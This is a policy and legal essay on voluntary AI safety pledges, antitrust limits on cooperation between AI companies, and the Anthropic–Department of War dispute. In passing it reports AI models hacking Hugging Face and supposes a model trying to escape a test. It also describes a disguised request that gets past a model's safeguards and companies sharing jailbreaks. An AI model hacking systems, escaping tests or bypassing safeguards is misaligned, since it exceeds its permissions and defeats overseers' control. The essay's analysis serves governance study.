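A low common standard could even help a careless company, which could say in its defence that it had done everything the industry promised. US courts don't have to accept that defence. In 1932 a federal appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though carrying them was not yet general practice. An AI company that fully complied with the accord could therefore still be held liable, unless legislators gave audited companies a safe harbour.

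The argument seems to be untested for AI pledges. OpenAI faces a class action over its models' hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but the plaintiffs are suing under California's computer-fraud law and, as Duball describes the case, not over a broken pledge. The hack also happened before the accord.

### Deception

A company could also face legal action for making misleading claims about keeping a promise. Under US federal law, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads consumers about something likely to affect their choices.

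Facebook's case shows how a voluntary promise can become binding. In 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission accused the company of breaking privacy promises that no law had required it to make. Facebook settled and agreed to independent privacy audits every two years for 20 years. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion after the commission found that it had violated the settlement order. The penalty was for violating that order, which existed only because Facebook had made the original promises.

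The AI accord is a harder case because it is difficult to prove that a company never intended to do something it said it would "aim" to do. Customers may not care whether ChatGPT's maker has a board committee, although a bank buying an AI agent might. A statement of fact is much riskier for a company than a promise. If a signatory announces on 31 December that it has hired an independent auditor, and the auditor turns out to be a subsidiary, the statement is false. The December deadlines therefore increase the accord's legal force somewhat, because they will produce statements that someone can check.

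It is less clear whether the federal government would act on them. When Trump listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he left out the Federal Trade Commission. Its chairman now helps lead the task force, so he should know more than most regulators about what the companies promised. But he would be suing companies over an accord that Trump presents as proof that they can police themselves.

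California has a more specific rule in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, which forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks. A false claim about the accord's controls could break this rule if the controls were meant to address a catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers. That is a larger penalty than the accord provides for, though small for any of the six signatories.

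If specific promises create legal risk, company lawyers will prefer vague ones or advise against signing. A government that wants precise pledges may have to offer something in return.

### Preparing the ground for law

Wildeford describes a common path from voluntary practice to regulation. Companies find out which precautions work, and legislators can then require the rest of the industry to adopt them without guessing. For example, airlines adopted safety practices through their trade associations that later formed the basis of federal aviation rules. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, instead sees the accord as a path to a standard for self-regulation.

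The accord's text acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations. The 2023 commitments went further, since the companies intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force. More than three years later, Congress hasn't passed such a law. Trump opposes one, and at the accord's signing his vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Johnson, who had discussed the idea for the accord with Zuckerberg, said that progress in AI had made the House's earlier legislative proposals obsolete.

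California provides better evidence that pledges can lead to law. Its act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, which is close to what companies had promised in Seoul the year before the act passed. The pledge didn't necessarily cause the law, but several large developers had already written such frameworks by then, so they could hardly argue that the requirement was impossible to meet.

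Aviation had decades for this process, whereas AI models improve within months. Wildeford worries that a serious accident could happen before voluntary practice turns into law. Pledges could speed up that change if they produced evidence legislators could use, such as what the auditors asked to see, what they found and how much the audits cost. If the first audits under the accord remain private, Congress will know little more about how to write an auditing law than it did before the companies signed.

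## Sharing information between rival companies under competition law

In 2023, companies pledged to share information about risks with governments and each other, but Wang and colleagues found that only OpenAI and Anthropic showed they had given the government any non-public information. A company that discovers a danger often has sensible reasons not to disclose it.

Suppose a developer called Alder finds that a kind of disguised request gets past its model's safeguards. The same trick may well work on its rival Birch's models. A warning would protect the public, but it would also show Birch how Alder's safeguards work and where they fail. If the warning leaked, Alder might lose customers, and anyone harmed by the flaw could use the warning to prove that Alder knew about it. Alder's lawyers would also worry about regular calls between the two firms' engineers, because a conversation about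 safeguards can turn to release dates and look like collusion.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists much the same fears of regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage and legal liability. It also advises against requiring companies to file a formal report after a voluntary warning, because they would then share less. The Forum's members would benefit from lighter duties, but the incentive to share less is real.

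It is harder to tell how much competition law in particular holds companies back. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) reports that Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 for guidance on what safety coordination the law allows. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already released. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the companies may have feared drawing regulators' attention. They may also just have been unwilling to hand an unreleased product to their closest rival.

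### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Forum's six members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share certain safety information with each other. Their experts and lawyers had spent the previous year working out what the agreement should cover, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

Members can share information about flaws in models, such as jailbreaks, and about threats, such as a group trying to steal or tamper with a model. They can also share information about "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or to act without human control. Information about capabilities is the most commercially sensitive, because it can reveal how advanced a company's next model is.

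The agreement therefore limits what recipients may do with the information. It lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security, including threat detection, model evaluations and repairs to a company's own systems. If Alder reports that its new model has become much better at writing attack software, Birch may design a test for that ability but may not use the report to improve a coding product. The rule is hard to enforce because Birch's engineers can't forget what they have read, but it is still legally useful because it helps the companies show what the exchange is for.

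By February 2026 members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security flaws and safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. They had also used the channel to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that are "dual-use", meaning they can serve harmless or harmful ends. In May the Forum reported that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements". It did not say how many warnings members had sent or how quickly, or name an attack that one member's warning had helped another to stop, so outsiders can't judge how well the agreement works.

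The agreement also has few participants. Amazon can receive warnings through it, but xAI and Nvidia cannot unless they have joined since May. The Forum planned a trial with other frontier developers and was still exploring how to share information with governments.

### Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse

The government's own channel deals mainly with flaws in ordinary software, which AI models now find in very large numbers. Executive Order 14409, which also set up the early-access framework, gave the Treasury 30 days under Section 2(d) to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and hospitals. The White House wanted the clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm that reported flaws are real and help distribute patches. The administration launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026, twelve days late.

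Suppose Alder's model finds a flaw in a program that thousands of hospitals use to transfer files. Alder can report it through VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Automated tools analyse and rank the report, and specialists at the institute's CERT Coordination Center can then contact whoever maintains the program. Once a patch exists, Gold Eagle is supposed to help hospitals and federal agencies decide how urgently to install it. Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but can't order a company to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

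The reporting route was changing within months of the launch. According to CERT/CC's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon*, the federal cybersecurity agency planned to require a new platform, VINCE-NT, for all reports sent to it after 17 November.

The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle had begun taking in and prioritising flaws from across industries, but gave no figures. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reported doubts among security experts. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said the CERT Coordination Center had too few paid analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait weeks or months. She also warned that a single store of unpatched flaws is "a juicy target for adversaries". Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor,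 saw no need for the government to intervene.

Several of the experts also objected to the Treasury being in charge. The Treasury was chosen partly because large banks were among the first companies to use Anthropic's Mythos. But software maintainers have built trust with the CERT Coordination Center over decades and have working relationships with the cybersecurity agency. Moussouris said the Treasury had no such relationships. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and the software security firm Chainguard have launched their own schemes. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, expects most people to keep reporting flaws first to whoever maintains the software.

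The clearinghouse looks more useful for deciding which patches are urgent. The security company Mandiant said in March that patches appeared on average seven days after attackers had a working exploit. The government knows which industries foreign hackers are targeting, so it can tell a water utility which of fifty patches to install tonight, which a software company usually can't do.

| | Forum agreement | Gold Eagle |
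|---|---|---|
| Subject | Flaws in AI models, threats to them and their dangerous abilities | Flaws in software, especially those that AI finds |
| Senders | The Forum's six members | AI companies, researchers and infrastructure operators |
| Recipients | The other members | Government-backed coordinators, then software makers and users |
| Government's role | None yet | Runs it |
| Published results | General claims of improvement | A statement that intake had begun |

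Neither channel was clearly designed for Alder to warn the government that Alder's own model had tried to escape from a test. The system that Emil Michael is building for the White House task force may fill that gap.

### The expiring law behind the warnings

Companies that share warnings about cyberattacks rely heavily on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act protects them from liability for sharing "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures, keeps what they share confidential and exempts the sharing from antitrust law (the American term for competition law). *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, advises companies to check whether their work with Gold Eagle qualifies for these protections and to seek protection by contract if it doesn't.

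The act's protections may lapse after 11 December 2026, when a stopgap extension ends, and banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). A long renewal has stalled in the Senate because Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists on adding a provision about speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). A company deciding in early December whether to join Gold Eagle therefore couldn't know whether the main legal protection for its reports would last the month.

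### From warnings to joint delays

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal *per se*, which means the companies can't defend a proven agreement by pointing to its benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. Section 1 doesn't apply to decisions a company makes entirely on its own, because they involve no agreement.

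Suppose Alder sends Birch a jailbreak it has just discovered. Both companies still set their own prices, build their own models and choose their own release dates, so the message hardly harms competition. The 2015 act may also exempt the message from competition law. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the act's existing wording covers research shared between AI developers, but thinks Congress should say so explicitly. The wording fits a method of breaking into a company's servers better than a trick for getting weapons advice out of a chatbot. The main risk for Alder is that its engineers include other information in the message, such as the launch date of the model they are trying to protect.

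Next, Alder and Birch agree on a common test for hacking ability. This can help customers and regulators compare models, and saves each company from inventing its own. It could also harm competition if the test is too expensive for smaller developers to run, or if it happens to favour Alder's and Birch's designs. A court would probably apply the rule of reason. The companies' position is stronger if they publish the test, let others help design it and leave each developer to decide what to do about a bad score.

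Finally, they agree that neither will release a model that fails the test until both are satisfied with the repairs. Felstead says a coordinated pause is potentially the most useful safety measure available, but that a court could easily see it as a restriction on output, which is among the main things the Sherman Act forbids. Customers would wait longer for better models because two rivals had agreed to delay them. Good intentions might not help much, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defence that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous construction.

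| Agreement | What each company still decides alone | Likely treatment in court |
|---|---|---|
| Share a new flaw | How to fix it, and everything about its products | Exempt if the 2015 act covers it, otherwise rule of reason |
| Use a common test | Whether to release a model that does badly | Rule of reason |
| Delay releases together | Very little about when to release | Possibly illegal *per se* |

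The legal risk grows as the companies give up more of their independence, though the agreement's value for safety may grow too. For example, a shared warning helps Birch fix a known flaw, but only a joint delay removes the pressure to launch before the flaw is fixed.

In an early example of this problem, OpenAI's charter commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI could stop competing unilaterally, but assisting a rival presumably requires the rival's consent, and Felstead argues that the resulting agreement might illegally restrict output. The clause's trigger is so vague that the question may never reach a court.

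### The September 2026 lawsuit

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down together. He wrote that the government should mediate the companies' discussions "or at least enable" them, by issuing a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied the same day that OpenAI did not need to wait for "an antitrust exemption or legislation" to start work. He also said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

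Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this gives subscribers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They point to Amodei's essay and to the approving replies that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis posted that day.

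The plaintiffs also cite a July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. This looks like the weaker part of the evidence, because the statement asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, and US law generally protects companies that jointly lobby the government, even for rules that would reduce competition. The plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption, or to a company slowing down by itself.

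The events of 12 September are more awkward for the companies. Courts can infer an agreement from a public invitation and rivals' acceptance of it, and Amodei proposed a slowdown that leaders of three rival companies endorsed the same day. But endorsing an idea is different from agreeing to delay a particular model. The plaintiffs would have to show that the companies reached a real agreement and that subscribers lost something because of it, which seems difficult, at least from public statements alone.

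According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint uses both sides of the exchange about the waiver. Amodei's request can suggest that he knew the talks were legally risky, and Altman's reply can suggest that OpenAI would go ahead anyway. A chief executive who reads the complaint may well conclude that it is safer not to discuss the law in public, which would make cooperation harder to scrutinise.

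Amodei and Altman may both be right, because they were describing different activities. Altman was talking about giving the public confidence in AI safety. Companies can do much of that individually, by hiring outside evaluators or publishing results, and they already share information about flaws through the Forum without a special waiver. Amodei wanted rivals to coordinate their pace, an activity for which good intentions offer the least protection under competition law.

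### What regulators and Congress could change

The quickest remedy is guidance from the government. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission used to have guidelines on collaboration between competitors, with "safety zones" for projects unlikely to cause harm, but withdrew them as outdated in December 2024. Felstead proposes a new version that explicitly covers AI safety research. The proposal may have some support, because Andrew Ferguson, now the commission's chairman, voted against the withdrawal. A company can also ask the Justice Department for a "business review", in which officials give their view of one specific plan, which takes more work but gives a more precise answer.

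Guidance indicates what federal officials are likely to do, but customers can still sue companies, as they did in the September case. A judge might find the guidelines persuasive but wouldn't have to follow them.

Congress could reduce that risk by extending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. It also allows for the recovery of legal fees. Its definition of a joint venture covers experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information, so a shared safety test might already qualify.

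The act would not cover a joint delay, because it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests amending it to allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk, as long as they are open, temporary and subject to review. Alder and Birch, for example, might have to publish the test result that triggered the delay, set an end date and let officials cancel the arrangement. They could still lose a lawsuit, but they would be able to explain their reasons for the delay in court and would face smaller damages.

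Amodei's waiver would go further if it made certain conversations immune from lawsuits. Congress wrote such an exemption into the 2015 cybersecurity act, and Felstead proposes a similar one for sharing information about frontier AI risks. A president or an agency probably couldn't grant full immunity alone, because customers could still sue even if federal officials promised not to. The political prospects also look poor. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies. An American waiver also wouldn't protect the companies from European competition law, and Constantin notes that there is nobody in Europe to ask for an equivalent.

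The government could also convene the companies, with officials setting the agenda, keeping minutes and stopping anyone who brings up prices or launch dates. Better still, each company could report separately to an agency, which could pass on the warning without naming its source. Birch would then learn about the jailbreak without speaking to Alder. Officials could likewise ask each company separately for a delay, as they did when they asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

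An official's presence doesn't make an illegal agreement legal. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse a scheme to raise prices by showing that government employees had known about it and tacitly approved. A convener makes improper talk less likely and gives the companies a better record to show a court, but each company must still make its own decisions.

### The case against exemptions

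The most obvious argument against an exemption is that companies could abuse it. Rivals that are allowed to discuss when a model is safe to release could also discuss when releasing it would suit them commercially, and outsiders would have trouble telling the two discussions apart. A few large developers could also adopt safety standards that only they can afford. Felstead acknowledges that the industry already shows signs of concentration, and he doesn't propose freeing AI companies from antitrust scrutiny.

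Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a "ruse" and propose another way to structure safety talks. The subscribers' complaint similarly objects that companies want to replace "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". If Alder thinks its model is dangerous, it can already hold the model back without asking anyone's permission, but this doesn't address the companies' concern that a careful developer loses customers to a careless one and the public ends up using the careless one's model.

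A stronger objection is that most useful cooperation doesn't need an exemption. The Forum's members have shared information about flaws for more than a year and a half under their existing legal safeguards, and a common test has a good chance of being found lawful under the rule of reason. Antitrust specialists seem to agree. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked experts about this for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of those who replied opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance.

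Guidance and a renewed 2015 act would probably be enough for warnings and common tests, but they would not settle whether a joint delay is legal. If Congress wants to allow one, a narrow amendment with an end date and public records seems much safer than a general waiver for "safety conversations", which companies could stretch to cover almost anything.

### A common limit on capability

OpenAI made that question more pressing on 30 November 2026, when Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human ability. The limits would move over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going past one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

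They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, an idea from Pachocki. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. If a model reads *N* words and gives the word that actually comes next a probability of *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. If the probability is one in two, the perplexity is 2. Lower scores are better, so a limit would presumably be a score that companies agreed not to go below without further safeguards. Such a limit is attractive because a single number is easy to compare across companies.

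Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He added that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves at tasks through trial and error. That training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its model became more dangerous.

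Kaplan objects to the measure, but a better one would not remove the legal difficulty. Anthropic can publish its scores on its own, and the companies could probably develop a common measure under the rule of reason. Agreeing to stop at a particular score would be much riskier, because each company would be promising its rivals to delay building a better product. The companies could reduce that risk by making separate commitments to a public body that sets the limit, with each company free to leave. But a government would have to be willing to set that limit, and in September Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy".

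## How free companies are to refuse

No US law punishes an AI company for refusing a government test or withdrawing from a pledge. A company may still hesitate to refuse, because the government that asks for its cooperation also buys software, investigates companies and grants favours.

Cooperation is voluntary only if refusing it carries no serious penalty. A government with so many roles can penalise a refusal without a law, for example by opening an investigation or turning the company's customers against it. A company can therefore have the legal right to refuse without being free to do so in practice.

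The claim about the government's power is hard to dispute after the events of February 2026. The claim about penalties is harder to assess, because every bargain involves pressure. A software company that wants hospitals as customers accepts privacy audits it would rather avoid, and people don't usually call that coercion. If every loss counted as a penalty, even an ordinary sale wouldn't be voluntary.

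### Withholding a benefit or punishing a refusal

One workable way to tell whether a government has punished a company for refusing is to compare that company with one that officials never approached. If the company misses out only on what the deal offered, the government has withheld a benefit, but if it ends up worse off in matters unrelated to the request, the government has punished it.

Suppose officials offer a developer called Alder a classified briefing on foreign hackers if it lets them test its new model. If Alder declines, it gets no briefing but is no worse off than before. An agency might also refuse to buy Alder's untested model. That is still only withholding a benefit, provided the agency treats other sellers the same way, because a buyer has its own reasons to want tested software. But officials would be punishing Alder if they told its private customers to stop buying from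 it.

The test is harder to apply when the company already has a government contract. Ending the contract makes the company worse off, but no supplier is entitled to keep a customer forever. It helps to ask whether the agency would have ended the contract even if it had no wish to punish the company or deter others. The agency's share of the company's business also matters, because losing a dominant customer can hurt as much as a fine.

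US courts similarly give the government more freedom when it acts as a customer than when it uses its powers as a government. TPAF (2026), a taxpayers' group, relied on a related idea in a brief supporting Anthropic, arguing that the government had imposed unconstitutional conditions "outside relevant contracting".

### The Department of War's demand

The best account of the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the facts that neither side contested. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department knew about these limits when it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth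 up to $200 million.

That autumn the department asked Anthropic to remove all its limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It also offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

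The department held that a private company should not have a veto over military operations. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors had never raised them. The Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The argument was therefore mainly about who should decide how the military may use Claude.

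Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to provide Claude without limits. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the whole government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. These threats are hard to reconcile because one treats the company as a danger and the other treats it as indispensable.

Anthropic refused publicly on the 26th. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. NNSA, Anthropic's partner on the nuclear classifier, issued stop-work orders. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company estimated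 that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

| Measure | Connected to the refused terms? | Withholding or punishing? | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying AI from another supplier | Yes | Withholding | Anthropic did not contest it |
| Excluding Claude from the department's systems and contractors' work on them | Partly | Disputed | Unlawful under one law, lawful under another |
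| Ending its use at every federal agency | No | Punishing | Unlawful |
| Barring military contractors from all business with Anthropic | No | Punishing | Unlawful; the government conceded that no statute allowed it |

The second row is the difficult one. A department can reasonably refuse to depend on a supplier whose terms it dislikes, but this department could have done so through ordinary purchasing rules. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that it chose a rarely used security statute instead. The supplier therefore faced a public accusation as well as the loss of business.

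### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic (2026) stressed in its appeal brief that the two designations rest on different statutes, which is why it had to sue in two courts. In California, Lin blocked the measures before her on 26 March and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for publicly criticising it.

Her strongest evidence was the government's behaviour. The day after the designation, Emil Michael, the undersecretary negotiating with Anthropic, emailed the company to say "we are very close here". He had also written the four-page memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, although the department's regulations assign that risk assessment to its intelligence undersecretary. In the memo, he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not reach or alter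 a model once the department had installed it, and the government stopped relying on that warning.

The government's remaining argument was that it distrusted Anthropic. According to Lawfare's summary, the government feared that Anthropic could build hidden guardrails into future models to enforce its own moral views. It cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, and said it would have judged the risk the same way if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin was not persuaded, partly because the department had worked with Anthropic under the same limits for two years without recording any such concern.

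On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that this distrust was sufficient to uphold the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to prevent uses the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In April, when the same judges declined to suspend the designation, they called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for it (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*).

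The majority has a point that a military can't fully inspect an AI model and may have to act on a doubt before it has proof. This could justify keeping Claude out of weapons systems, but it is a poor reason for the Treasury to stop using Claude or for a contractor to end unrelated business with Anthropic. The appeals court was not ruling on those measures, but its decision still gives the department wide discretion. CCIA, a technology industry association that had backed Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now know less about what could make them a supply chain risk.

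On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that the case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile the Pentagon can keep Claude out of defence work, although Claude is back on the price list for other agencies.

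### What the dispute means for voluntary cooperation

The dispute was about the terms of a sale, so it isn't an example of the government punishing a company for declining a safety test. Anthropic also kept cooperating. It briefed officials on its Mythos model before releasing it to outsiders in April, and later gave government partners access. In May, CAISI described its testing partnership with Anthropic as ongoing.

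But the dispute shows what the government can do to a company that refuses it. Officials acted within a day of Anthropic's public refusal, and the company needed four weeks to get a court to block most of the measures. A smaller company might not have lasted that long or been able to pay for two lawsuits. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. The government's lawyer would not answer yes or no when she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president.

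Some evidence suggests that companies can decline without being penalised. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the September 2026 accord, and there is no public sign that the government has penalised either. But both are very large suppliers, which may protect them, and not signing is less of an affront than publicly refusing during a negotiation.

### If a company declined testing

The government would have trouble forcing a company to hand over a model for testing. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, examined the law most likely to allow it, the Defense Production Act of 1950. Congress passed the act so that the government could get essential goods from private industry in an emergency, and its main parts fit testing badly:

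- **Title I** lets the president make companies accept and prioritise contracts needed for national defence. A safety test of a commercial model isn't obviously such a contract.
- **Title III** offers loans, grants and similar incentives to produce critical goods, so it doesn't compel anyone.
- **Title VII** lets the government collect information from companies, including by inspecting their books and property. Its usual purpose is to find weak points in the supply chains that the country would need in a war.

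President Biden did use the act in 2023 to require AI testing, but Trump rescinded that order in 2025. Ball and Frazier think courts would probably reject the use of two alternatives, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934, because using either would require stretching its meaning.

Their conclusion is persuasive but not settled law. Ball had also joined a brief supporting Anthropic against the department. Hegseth's threat probably had a stronger legal basis than a demand for testing would, because he wanted a product the military already used, which is closer to a Title I contract. He never carried out the threat, so no court has ruled on it.

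Executive Order 14409 doesn't fill the gap, because section 3(c) rules out compulsory licences. But Ropes & Gray call the order voluntary "in form" and warn that it could "harden into de facto compliance expectations". They expect companies that stay out to face informal pressure or damage to their reputation, especially once competitors take part.

The clause limits what officials can require, but companies could still feel obliged to cooperate, as the lawyers predict. Not all of that pressure is coercive. If a bank prefers a model that the government has reviewed, a developer that skipped the review loses a sale, but no official has punished it. An agency would be punishing the developer if it delayed an unrelated export licence for skipping the review.

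Officials could also use purchasing powers against a company that declined a test. After the September ruling, the Department of War could argue that an untested model is a supply chain risk to its own systems. That argument might be stronger than its case against Anthropic, whose models the department had tested before using them. The company that declined the test could still release its model to everyone else.

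It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is cooperating willingly or out of fear. When the White House asked OpenAI in June to limit the release of GPT-5.6, nobody reported a threat. But OpenAI had seen the government try to cut off its main rival four months earlier, and may have felt pressure to comply even without a threat.

### Can a dependent agency judge a company?

Dependence can also weaken the government. An agency that relies on a company's product may not want to find fault with it, and one that relies on the company's permission to test may hesitate to publish bad news.

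The Department of War was in the first position. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and then gave his department up to six months to stop using a product that it called an unacceptable threat. The delay shows that a department can find it hard to act on its own warning when it needs the product. It doesn't prove that the accusation was insincere, because a sudden withdrawal could also have been dangerous.

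The NSA is in a more awkward position. Its director designates covered frontier models, and Lin's order cites news reports from around April that the agency had itself begun deploying Mythos. An agency that wants to use a model could be tempted to clear it quickly, or to designate it as covered to get early access. No public evidence shows that the NSA has done either, but the benchmark is classified, so outsiders couldn't easily find out.

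CAISI buys little and depends mainly on companies' goodwill. Its roles also conflicted in 2026. Its parent, the Commerce Department, removed Anthropic's products from some offices in March and was a defendant in Anthropic's lawsuit while CAISI was updating its testing agreement with the company.

An agency can depend less on a supplier by holding the model's weights itself. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that open models therefore give governments more control than a vendor's service does. The Department of War already had some of this control, since Anthropic could not switch off installed copies of Claude. But the department would still need a supplier for its next model, and it is unlikely to choose the leading open reasoning models because, as Grogan notes, they are mostly Chinese.

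### Separating the tester from the buyer

A more practical remedy is to separate testing, buying and negotiating. Buyers could read the test results, but testers would take no part in contracts and would not change a finding because of a dispute over terms. The official negotiating with a company would never write the company's risk assessment. The Department of War's regulations already assigned that task to someone else, so in Anthropic's case following them would have been enough.

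The White House task force is taking the opposite approach, since Michael is building its system for reporting breaches and jailbreaks. A company in a contract dispute with his department might hesitate to send him evidence that its model had failed.

The agencies that use AI for secret work often have the best people to test it. Taking the NSA out of cyber testing, for example, would make the tests worse. The NSA could instead keep its testers in a different office from the staff who use the models, and leave the final designation to a body that doesn't use them.

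It would also give little protection against an order from the president. Trump's February directive applied to agencies that had no part in the dispute, and it would have applied to an independent-minded testing office too. Congress could do more by forbidding agencies from penalizing a company in unrelated decisions for declining a test. CAISI could put the same promise in its testing agreements now, but a company could more easily enforce a statute than a memorandum of understanding.

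## Why companies join, and what voluntary schemes achieved in other industries

Fear of punishment may explain why a company complies with a direct request, but companies also join schemes they could safely ignore. Economists often explain this by the background threat of a binding rule if voluntary action fails. A company may accept a burden now to avoid a larger one later.

### Bargaining under a threat

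*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) models this bargain between a regulator and a polluting firm. Suppose a law would cost the firm $100 million and has a 30% chance of passing without an agreement. The firm's expected cost is $30 million, so it will accept any agreement that costs less. The regulator may settle for less than the law would achieve, because the law might never pass. An agreement can also be cheaper for both sides. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) mentions lower administrative costs, and lower compliance costs because the firm has more flexibility.

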